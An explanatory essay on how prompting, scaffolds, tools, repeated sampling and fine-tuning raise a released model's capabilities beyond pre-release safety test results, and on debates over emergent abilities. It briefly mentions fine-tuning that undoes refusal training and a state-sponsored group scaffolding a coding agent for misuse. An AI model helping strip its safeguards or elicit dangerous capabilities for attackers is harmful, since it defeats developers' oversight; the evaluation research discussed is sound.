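# Capability gains after release: scaffolding, prompting and fine-tuning as a source of surprise

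## What can change after a model's training is finished

Capability gains after release are increases in what people can get an AI model to do after its developer releases it, without repeating the long and expensive first stage of its training. Users write better prompts, connect the model to tools, build software that runs it in a loop, give it more computing time, or train it a little further on their own data. These gains matter for AI safety because developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities (abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as advanced hacking or help with biological weapons) before release, and choose safeguards based on the results. If people can later get more out of a model than the testers did, those safeguards may be based on an underestimate of its capabilities.

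Some researchers hold that nobody can foresee the dangerous capabilities of a deployed model. The familiar argument for this view is based on scale-driven emergence, in which larger models show abilities that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. Capability gains after release provide another argument, which doesn't depend on sudden jumps during training. Whether this argument is stronger depends on how scaffolding, prompting and fine-tuning work, and on what exactly people fail to foresee.

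### One model, from pretraining to release

A large language model is a neural network, a set of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. During pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each error, the training procedure shifts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

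The developer then trains the base model further, in a stage called post-training. This stage uses examples of good answers, human ratings, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. Most post-training happens before release, so the product that the developer tests and ships already includes its benefits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and more training data.

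A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send text through an interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them.

From this point on, prompts, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts and longer computation leave every weight exactly as it was. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of data, alters them. Anyone who can send the model text can try the methods that leave the weights alone. Fine-tuning requires a copy of the weights or a paid service through which the developer does the training on a customer's data. (Developers also continue post-training themselves and ship updated versions, sometimes under the old name, and those have new weights too.)

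The literature has several overlapping names for these changes. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use "post-training enhancements" for any technique that raises performance after pretraining, before or after release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, set a later starting point that excludes the standard post-training every developer now does.

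### How each method raises a score

A language model produces one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. Prompting works by changing that text. If a user places a few solved examples before a question, the most probable continuation becomes another solution in the same form, and a model that would have rambled or misread the task now answers it. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its intermediate reasoning before the answer. A model that answers immediately has only a fixed amount of computation between reading the question and producing the first token of its answer. Writing out the reasoning lets it break a hard problem into smaller steps, each building on the text of the earlier ones, and the total computation grows with the length of the text. Davidson and colleagues estimate that an answer of this kind costs roughly ten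 times as much to produce.

To use a tool for something it cannot do well itself, a model writes a request in an agreed format, such as an arithmetic expression between two markers. Ordinary software detects the request, runs the calculator or search engine, and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there. Some models pick up the format from instructions in the prompt, while others need training. Toolformer, one of the early systems that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, was fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools, using about 0.1% of the compute that pretraining had taken.

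A scaffold, also called a harness, extends this into a loop. The program gives the model a goal, a list of permitted actions and a record of what has happened so far. The model names an action, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Designers then add parts to address the loop's failures. They can add a notes file for when the record grows too long for the model to take in, assign sub-tasks to separate copies of the model, or require a test run before the model submits anything. Google's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger in this way, and Goemans and colleagues credit it as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw previously unknown to the software's makers.

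People can also run the model many times and keep one answer. Language models normally choose among probable tokens with some randomness, so repeated runs on one problem give different attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, split the benefit into coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, and precision, the ability to pick out the right attempt. They tested an open model on a set of real software issues, using the projects' own test suites to check its attempts. The share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250. The best published system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

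Longer inference means using more computation each time the model is run, either for more parallel attempts or for a single, much longer chain of thought. Longer chains of thought did little for early models. According to Goemans and colleagues, reinforcement learning during post-training enabled later models to benefit from them, and "reasoning models" appeared in late 2024. How much a user can gain from more computation after release therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

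Fine-tuning works like pretraining on a smaller scale, comparing the model's output with a target and adjusting the weights, example by example. Depending on the data, it can teach a model a format, a specialised subject or how to use a tool, and it can also undo a developer's training to refuse harmful requests. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed, which included methods other than fine-tuning, improved performance on at least one benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

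A model is a file of weights, while a system is that file together with its prompt, tools, scaffold and computing budget. Any test or real-world use of a model involves a system. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compare a model to a carpenter, who can do more with better tools even without learning anything new. Goemans and colleagues add that developers cannot access some of the tools a model might be given. A government could connect a model to classified data on software flaws or to restricted laboratory equipment, and the developer's tests would not have included either.

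### Two calculations

Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, and someone runs it 50 times with a checker that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. They fail only if all 50 attempts fail, which has probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. Their chance of success is therefore about 92%, with no change to the model's weights. In general, with a success rate p per attempt and k attempts, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

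The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. This holds well for a single problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tracked 128 mathematics problems and found that the failure rate on each fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. The formula breaks down when it is applied to an average over many problems. A benchmark score of 5% can come from a model that solves a tenth of the tasks half the time and the rest never, and then no number of attempts brings it above 10%. Real benchmarks lie between this extreme and one where every problem is equally hard. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, describes a small open model that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Equal difficulty would imply 96% coverage after ten attempts,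 but the measured rates for each problem imply 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

The assumption of a perfect checker is the more fragile one. Iyengar derives the chance of a correct final answer when the checker makes mistakes. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, s the probability that the checker accepts an attempt, and N the number of attempts. If the final answer is drawn at random from the accepted attempts, the chance that it is correct is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), which can never exceed a/s. If the checker in the first example accepts every correct answer but also accepts one wrong answer in twenty, a is 0.05 and s is 0.0975, so the chance of a correct final answer cannot exceed about 51%, however many attempts the person makes.

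| Attempts | One task at 5%, perfect checker | The same task, checker passes 5% of wrong answers | Average of 5%: a tenth of tasks at 50%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 51% | 10% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 51% | 10% |

Faulty checkers are common. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran the passing programs through a stricter set. Those from weaker models were wrong more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the researchers penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Selecting correct answers is even harder without an automatic checker. Brown and colleagues raised coverage on mathematics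 problems from 82.9% to 98.4% by increasing attempts from 100 to 10,000, but the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as taking the most common one, raised the final score only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The method therefore matters more for some dangers than for others. An attacker trying to break into a computer often learns at once whether an attempt worked, which is close to having a perfect checker. Checking whether a laboratory procedure for a pathogen is correct requires carrying it out, which is slow and expensive.

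Small gains in reliability per step can produce large gains on long tasks. If a system must get all 20 steps of a task right, its chance of success is 12% (0.9^20) at 90% reliability per step and 67% at 98%. A better prompt or tool that made this improvement of eight percentage points per step would raise the success rate on the whole task by 55 points. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the reliability per step. The longest task a system has at least a 50% chance of finishing is therefore 6 steps at 90% reliability and 34 at 98%.

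The simplicity here also comes from assuming that steps fail independently, reliability stays constant, and errors are never repaired. Sinha and colleagues tested whether reliability stays constant. They gave models a table that assigned a number to each word, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total, which requires neither knowledge nor planning. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when the researchers had planted more wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, so the models' own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not show it.

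Much of what a good scaffold contributes is repairing failed steps, which counteracts the compounding of errors. If a program can detect a failed step and let the model retry it once, and the retry is independent of the first attempt, the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%. The 20-step task then succeeds 82% of the time. The program that detects failures is a checker, with all the weaknesses described above.

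### What a test score can establish

Completing a task shows that a model can do it under the test conditions, but failing doesn't show that the model would also fail with a different prompt, scaffold or budget. A capability score is therefore a lower bound, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) puts it. The score measures what the developer was able to get from the model, and an outsider with a better harness, more compute or different intuitions about the model can exceed it.

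Researchers call those efforts elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would give. In the first example above, a tester who allowed one attempt would report 5%, while a tester with 50 attempts and a good checker would report 92%, a gap of 87 points. The size of the gap depends on the better effort chosen for comparison, since 50 attempts are themselves a poor effort compared with 5,000. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers therefore increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time, and leave aside the absolute ceiling, which no test can find.

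A test score may be too high to serve as a lower bound on a model's ability if the model saw the answers during training or a faulty checker passed wrong ones. Even a sound score can mislead about work outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the similar-sounding term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and notes that they often seem to overstate usefulness. One model can have both gaps. For example, people may be able to raise its score on a hacking test well above the published figure, but it may still be less useful to a real intruder than the higher score suggests.

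When a model has already been released, its elicitation gap is called an elicitation overhang, meaning performance it hasn't yet shown but that someone may later draw out. Older texts call this a "capabilities overhang". Anderljung and colleagues use that phrase to describe how users keep discovering prompts that make an existing model perform markedly better, including simply asking it to reason step by step.

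Since January 2026, "capability overhang" has also had a commercial meaning. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* applies it to the gap between what current AI tools can do and what ordinary people use them for, and Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, applies it to countries that lag behind others in adoption. If most office workers use a model only to polish emails while a few have it run whole analyses, that is an overhang in OpenAI's sense. The technical overhang consists of performance that nobody has yet shown, so a safety tester learns nothing new from a case like this, where some users have already shown what the model can do.

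### Four things that can be unforeseen

People who call a released model's capabilities unforeseeable may mean that nobody could tell whether an ability exists, how strong it is, when it will appear, or who will be able to obtain it. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

A test with few attempts can miss an ability that a model has. If a model succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts, a test of 20 attempts has a 98% chance of showing no success, while someone who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small model, Gemma-2B, which solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Extra attempts did not help models from the older Pythia family, which solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen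 little code in training.

A harder question is whether fine-tuning uncovers abilities a model already has or creates new ones. The AI newsletter Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* defends the first view, comparing a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team starts the season with and tunes all year. Its best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand practice problems can raise mathematics scores further than millions of worked solutions did, which is hard to explain unless much of the skill was already there. The newsletter acknowledges that further training can also teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. The distinction matters for safety testing because a sufficiently thorough test before release could find an ability that fine-tuning later uncovers, but not one that the model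 later gains from somebody else's data.

The formulas above give the gain from repeated attempts when the success rate on each problem and the checker's error rate are known. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues consider forecasts more promising for inference compute than for scaffolds. People mostly learn how much a new scaffold changes the reliability of each step by building it, and a small error in estimating that change becomes a large one over a long task.

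When a released model shows a new ability can depend on when someone thinks of the method that brings it out. Step-by-step prompting needed no new hardware or training, and it worked on models already in use as soon as someone tried it. Failures can stay hidden in the same way. Anderljung and colleagues mention that a user came across the string "solidgoldmagikarp", which made GPT-3 malfunction, years after the model's first deployment. A developer could correctly predict every ability its model will eventually show and still not know when someone will discover the methods that bring them out.

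Who obtains an ability depends largely on cost. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost $50 million. Few organisations could spend that much, but a great many can afford a scaffold or a modest fine-tuning run. Published scaffold designs also spread freely. Goemans and colleagues concede that most systems built on leading models do not extend what is possible. They also concede that the best-known demonstrations of scaffolding relied on models at or near the frontier, so whoever controls access to those models still has a good deal of control. But they argue that cheap methods let more people reach a given level of danger even when the highest level does not rise. Restricted assets pose the opposite problem, because a developer could probably list the few governments able to pair its model with classified data on software flaws but would have almost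 no means of estimating what they would gain.

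## Two arguments that dangerous abilities cannot be foreseen

Policy papers often conflate two arguments that dangerous abilities cannot be foreseen. One is based on scale, and the other on what people later elicit from a finished model. The two arguments rest on different evidence and concern different models.

### The argument from scale

Developers can predict a larger model's loss quite precisely before they train it. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over a large body of text. It falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as model size, training data and training compute grow together. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

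It is much harder to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) contrasts the smooth loss curve with several abilities that appeared abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed below 30%, while the largest, with 280 billion, reached 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task contributes only a tiny part of the average loss, so performance on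 it can change quickly while the loss changes smoothly.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it. Their strongest example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the design of the network or its training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much training compute, so GPT-3's developers had misjudged why it failed.

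At its strongest, the argument from scale runs as follows:

1. Developers can predict a larger model's loss, but not which specific abilities will come with it.
2. Some abilities are absent from all smaller models, so extrapolating from those models gives no warning of them.
3. Dangerous capabilities are specific abilities, and there is no known reason why they should be an exception.
4. Therefore, before training a larger model, nobody can tell which dangerous capabilities it will have.

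The third premise is an extrapolation. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of abrupt change involve fairly harmless abilities, and say only that harmful ones may behave the same way.

### The argument from elicitation

Anderljung and colleagues make the argument from scale and then discuss what happens after release, both under the heading "The Unexpected Capabilities Problem". Besides the methods described earlier, they list automated prompt engineering, in which a language model writes and tests prompts. They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do.

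A regulator can sensibly treat both under one heading, because it has to deal with an unexpected danger wherever it comes from. But the remedies differ. Among the safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues discuss, avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations addresses surprises from scale, and repeating risk assessments when new information appears after deployment addresses surprises from elicitation.

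Goemans and colleagues develop the second argument much further. They sort what they call "non-model gains" into three kinds. One kind, inference gain, comes from using more computation when the model is run. For example, a method called recursive self-aggregation brought Qwen3-4B, an open model with only 4 billion parameters, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. So even if a developer restricts access to its best model, people may be able to get similar results from a weaker one that anyone can download.

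Systems gain comes from custom scaffolds, elaborate prompts, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. As an example of misuse, Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the autumn of 2025. Asset gain comes from restricted resources such as classified data. There is less evidence for asset gain, because the people who hold such resources don't publish what they achieve with them. Goemans and colleagues rely on Davidson and colleagues' finding that specialised datasets can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. This suggests what secret data might do, but doesn't measure its effect. Goemans and colleagues also expect further gains from robot bodies, from models that keep learning while in use, and from large numbers of AI systems interacting. Different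 kinds of gain can also combine. For example, an agent that looks for software flaws needs a scaffold to recognise them and a large computing budget to search many programs.

The argument from elicitation can be put like this:

1. What people can get a model to do depends on its prompt, tools, scaffold, computing budget and further training, as well as on its original weights.
2. After release, many people will try combinations of these that the developer did not try, and some will have resources that the developer lacks.
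3. Some of these combinations will raise a dangerous capability well above the level that the developer measured.
4. Therefore, even after testing a model, its developer cannot tell which dangerous capabilities people will obtain from it.

Few people would dispute the first two premises. The third concerns the size of the gains, and the conclusion also requires that nobody could have estimated them. Goemans and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They argue that testing before release will become less effective as the main safeguard, and they recommend investing in forecasts.

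In a section on alternative views, they answer the objection that the base model still sets the limit. Their main reply is that cheap methods let more people reach a dangerous level. This gives up part of the claim that the danger is unforeseeable, because if leading models have already reached that level, people know the ability is attainable and are uncertain only about who will obtain it and when. They answer the objection more directly when they argue that simple tools bring diminishing returns as models improve, but complex scaffolds can bring increasing returns, so a better base model may leave more room for surprise. They also address the objection that their proposed remedies are premature or impractical. They accept much of it and argue for preparing early anyway, but this doesn't affect whether anyone can foresee the gains.

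### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

The main objection to the argument from scale is that many sudden jumps in measured ability come from how researchers score answers, while the models themselves improve gradually. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of a correct answer is p^10. The average number of wrong tokens is 10 × (1 − p).

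| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The share of completely correct answers barely rises as accuracy per token goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then climbs from 11% to 60% as accuracy goes from 0.8 to 0.95. The number of wrong tokens, by contrast, falls steadily throughout. Small tests exaggerate the difference. At an accuracy of 0.5 per token, a model has a 91% chance of getting no answers right on a test of 100 questions, so it will probably appear unable to do the task at all.

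Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account in several ways. They gave models from the GPT-3 family multiplication and addition problems on which performance had seemed to jump. When they counted wrong tokens, the improvement was gradual. When they kept the strict rule but used many more problems, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the abilities previously labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives full credit if the model rates the correct option as the most probable and no credit otherwise. When they scored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately made a new ability seem to appear suddenly. They trained image-processing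 networks whose errors shrank gradually with size, but counted an image as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact matching can disguise gradual progress, and showed on six BIG-Bench tasks that the probability of the correct answer was improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct. The Brier score results partly address that objection.

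If the objection is right, the second premise of the argument from scale is too strong, because sufficiently fine measurements of smaller models do provide warning. But a smooth measure isn't always the one that matters. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Likewise, someone who needs working attack code gains little from code that is nine-tenths right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the choice of metric also depends on what the metric shows about mastery of the task.

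The objection is therefore most useful for forecasting. A developer can track accuracy per token in small models, extend the trend to a larger one, and use the formula to estimate when complete answers will become common. The estimate will be rough because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, errors are not independent. They also say that they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and claim only that some of the reported ones appear to be artefacts.

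### Thresholds that remain under smoother measures

The best-known reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested copies saved throughout training on twelve benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics word problems in English and Chinese, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

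Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with two smooth measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. The Brier score improved a little before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75, the score a model would get by giving all four options equal probability. The improvement therefore didn't reflect any knowledge of the answers. They concluded that emergence is better defined by loss than by size. They call an ability emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

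The definition allows a prediction. For a fixed amount of training data, a scaling law gives the loss of a model with N parameters as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. Here L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If an ability begins at a loss of η, the smallest model that has it has N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. Anyone who knew η could work this out before training. But models whose loss is above η all score at chance, so researchers can't determine η from their scores. Even after one model has crossed the threshold, the value of η carries over poorly to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens.

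The result is also less dramatic than the word "emergence" suggests. Du and colleagues found that the ability starts late, but scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. A developer who tests saved copies during training therefore has a fair chance of noticing the start.

Later studies have found evidence on both sides. Berti and colleagues describe two of them. In one, Sun and Wang examined thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. In the other, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, and the sharp change appeared in the loss itself. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt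 changes under several continuous measures.

In work also described in the survey by Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on tasks such as counting, changing only the random starting point. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the models split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size could see a sudden jump. Leading developers can't afford to train their largest model hundreds of times. They might know the odds that an ability will appear and still not know whether the model they are about to train will have it.

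Some of the dispute is about what counts as emergence. Krakauer and colleagues, whose view Berti and colleagues largely adopt, say that a score curve cannot show whether an ability is emergent, because that requires finding a new mechanism inside the network. Without one, "emergence" describes only the observer's surprise. For safety testing, though, that surprise is the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, which seems fair. Many of the famous jumps probably came from the scoring rule, but some abilities do seem to begin at points that testing smaller models doesn't reveal.

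### The same objection applied to scaffolds

Advocates of the argument from elicitation sometimes cite scaffolds that greatly raised a model's score. The table above applies to these cases too, with steps in place of tokens. In the 20-step task described earlier, raising reliability per step from 90% to 98% lifts the completion rate from 12% to 67%, but the average number of successful steps rises only from 18 to 19.6 (if the program attempts every step). So a person who discounts sudden emergence because of the scoring rule should also discount a sudden jump from a scaffold if the only evidence is the share of tasks completed.

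This weakens the argument from elicitation less, because that argument doesn't require the gain to be sudden. A slow, steady improvement after release will still make the developer's test result out of date. A developer planning a model with ten times the training compute knows how far along the curve it will be, but scaffolds have no quantity comparable to compute, so even a perfectly smooth measure doesn't provide a curve to extend. The measure does show how close a model is to finishing a task. A tester who sees most attempts fail at one step out of ten has good reason to expect that a small improvement could have a large effect.

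### Which model each argument concerns

The argument from scale is about models that have not been trained yet. Once a model exists, its developer can test it. Even if three-digit addition appeared abruptly between one GPT-3 model and the next, a tester could find it in the larger model by asking for a few sums. The argument therefore matters when deciding whether to begin a training run and how carefully to guard the weights until testing is done. It doesn't show that a deployed model's capabilities are unforeseeable, because by then the developer has had the chance to test for them.

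For anyone worried about deployed systems, the main advantage of the argument from elicitation is that it concerns the same model the developer tested. According to this argument, a developer could run every planned test competently and still measure less capability than people later get from the model.

A third source of surprise, which depends on neither argument, is that the developer never tested for the ability. Ganguli and colleagues point out that language models accept any input on any subject, so areas of competence can go unnoticed until someone tries them. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything. To make the same point about harm, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They thought nobody should use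 a language model for this, and chose it partly because developers were not typically deploying models for it, so a harmful ability could develop without attracting attention.

An ability that nobody tested for may have grown smoothly with scale, and a plain question may be enough to reveal it. The remedy is to test more subjects, not to build better scaffolds. Anderljung and colleagues are right that nobody can test everything a general-purpose model might be good at, but developers don't need to know about every ability. They will at least have tested for the dangers already on their list, such as hacking and biological weapons, though it remains uncertain how well those tests elicited the model's abilities. Incomplete testing is a more serious problem for dangers that nobody has thought to list.

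The argument from elicitation also has a weak step, because a test score can be only a lower bound on a model's abilities and still help to predict the rest. The world record for the 100 metres is only a lower bound on how fast a human can run, but its history supports an estimate, and nobody expects someone to run it in eight seconds next year. A model's success rates with one, ten and a hundred attempts can similarly support an estimate of its success rate with more attempts than the tester can run. The unmeasured part is unforeseeable only if it is large and nothing known about the model, or about earlier models, would have indicated its size. That may be true for new kinds of scaffold but not for repeated attempts.

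The argument from scale has a similar weakness. That small models lack an ability is weak evidence that it is unpredictable if there are other ways to get a warning. Some researchers have tried to get such a warning by fine-tuning the small models first.

### Methods that help only larger models

Whether an elicitation technique works can also depend on scale. Wei and colleagues extend the word "emergent" to techniques that bring no benefit, or do harm, until a model is large enough. Their best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, which beat ordinary prompting on mathematics word problems only in models trained with about 10^23 floating-point operations (individual calculations). At the time, that meant a LaMDA model with 68 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and helped only at around 68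 billion. Asking a model to judge whether its own answer was true became the better way to measure its confidence only at the largest size tested, 52 billion parameters. But the thresholds vary widely. Fine-tuning models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition already helped at 40 million parameters.

The scoring rule may account for some of this, since the researchers marked only final answers to the word problems, but it is a less convincing explanation for methods that make small models perform worse. A strict rule can hide a small benefit, but on a set of similar questions it shouldn't turn a benefit into a loss.

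A developer who tried chain-of-thought prompting on a model with 8 billion parameters would have seen it fail and could not have inferred from this that it would work on the next generation. Forecasters therefore have to allow for a future model's unknown abilities and for old techniques that will start to work on it. Anyone testing a new model also has a reason to retry methods that failed on the previous one. A more recent example is very long chains of thought, which helped only after developers had trained models for them.

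Better methods can also bring an emergent ability within reach of smaller models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, although LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had not. They suggest better training data and design changes as possible reasons. Researchers also reported that fine-tuning on instructions needed 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. The Qwen model that Goemans and colleagues mention gains from extended reasoning with 4 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size that chain-of-thought prompting required in 2022.

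The claim that an ability "emerges at 100 billion parameters" therefore depends on the training and prompting methods in use at the time. This matters for rules that exempt models below a certain size or amount of training compute, because better methods may later give an exempt model abilities that only larger models had when it was released.

### The view that emergence is mostly in-context learning

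In their summary of *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues attribute most apparent emergence to in-context learning, a model's ability to do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. They hold that in-context learning, memory and skill with language together explain both what models can do and where they fail, and they reject the idea that scale gives models hidden reasoning abilities.

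Their main experiment, according to Berti and colleagues, tested four families of models on 22 tasks without examples in the prompt. The models did only slightly better than guessing on almost every task. The two exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words, which depends on language skill.

Models fine-tuned to follow instructions seem to contradict this, since they can do many tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues propose that such a model relates the instruction to the kind of examples it would otherwise need, then uses the same underlying mechanism. To test this, they compared an instruction-tuned model given no examples with a GPT model given examples but no instruction tuning. The two solved largely the same tasks, which would be surprising if one of them had acquired a general ability to reason. The overlap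 is suggestive, but it could also arise because some tasks are easier than others for any language model. The researchers could not test GPT-4 because its developer had not made the base version available.

They infer from this that people can deploy such models "without concerns regarding latent hazardous abilities" and without fear of an existential threat. They accept that people can misuse the models in other ways, such as producing misinformation. They also predict that increasing model size alone is unlikely to produce emergent reasoning.

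Berti and colleagues reply that the experiments used models that are now old. They point to later systems such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of doctoral-level science questions. High scores alone don't show which mechanism produced them, so they don't refute the theory for the models Lu and colleagues tested. But the newer systems do undermine the reassurance, because developers made these reasoning models by adding reinforcement learning and longer inference. The prediction about size alone may be correct and still be of little use for predicting what developers will produce.

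The inference about hazards is also much weaker for misuse. Lu and colleagues are mainly concerned with a model that might plan and reason towards some end of its own, without anyone showing it what to do. Their results are some evidence against that danger, at least for the models they tested. But a person who wants help with an attack can put instructions and examples in the prompt, and the harm to the victim is much the same whether the ability was inherent in the model or depended on those examples.

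If abilities depend so heavily on the prompt, better prompts may draw more out of models already in use. Lu and colleagues cite the need for careful prompt engineering as evidence for their theory. So if the theory is right, it weakens the argument from scale and gives some support to the argument from elicitation.

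## Pooled results from published papers

The argument from elicitation depends on evidence that the gains are large. By 2023 researchers had published dozens of techniques for improving a trained model's performance, but each team had tested its technique on its own benchmarks. The results were hard to compare because a ten-point gain on a mathematics test may be a bigger or smaller advance than a ten-point gain on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a single unit, which later studies still use.

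### Compute-equivalent gain

The unit is training compute. Models trained with more compute generally score higher, so an improvement can be restated as the extra training that would have produced it. Working out the compute-equivalent gain of a technique takes four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
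3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The definition assumes that developers used the compute optimally, balancing model size against the amount of training text. If they trained the larger model badly, the technique looks better than it is.

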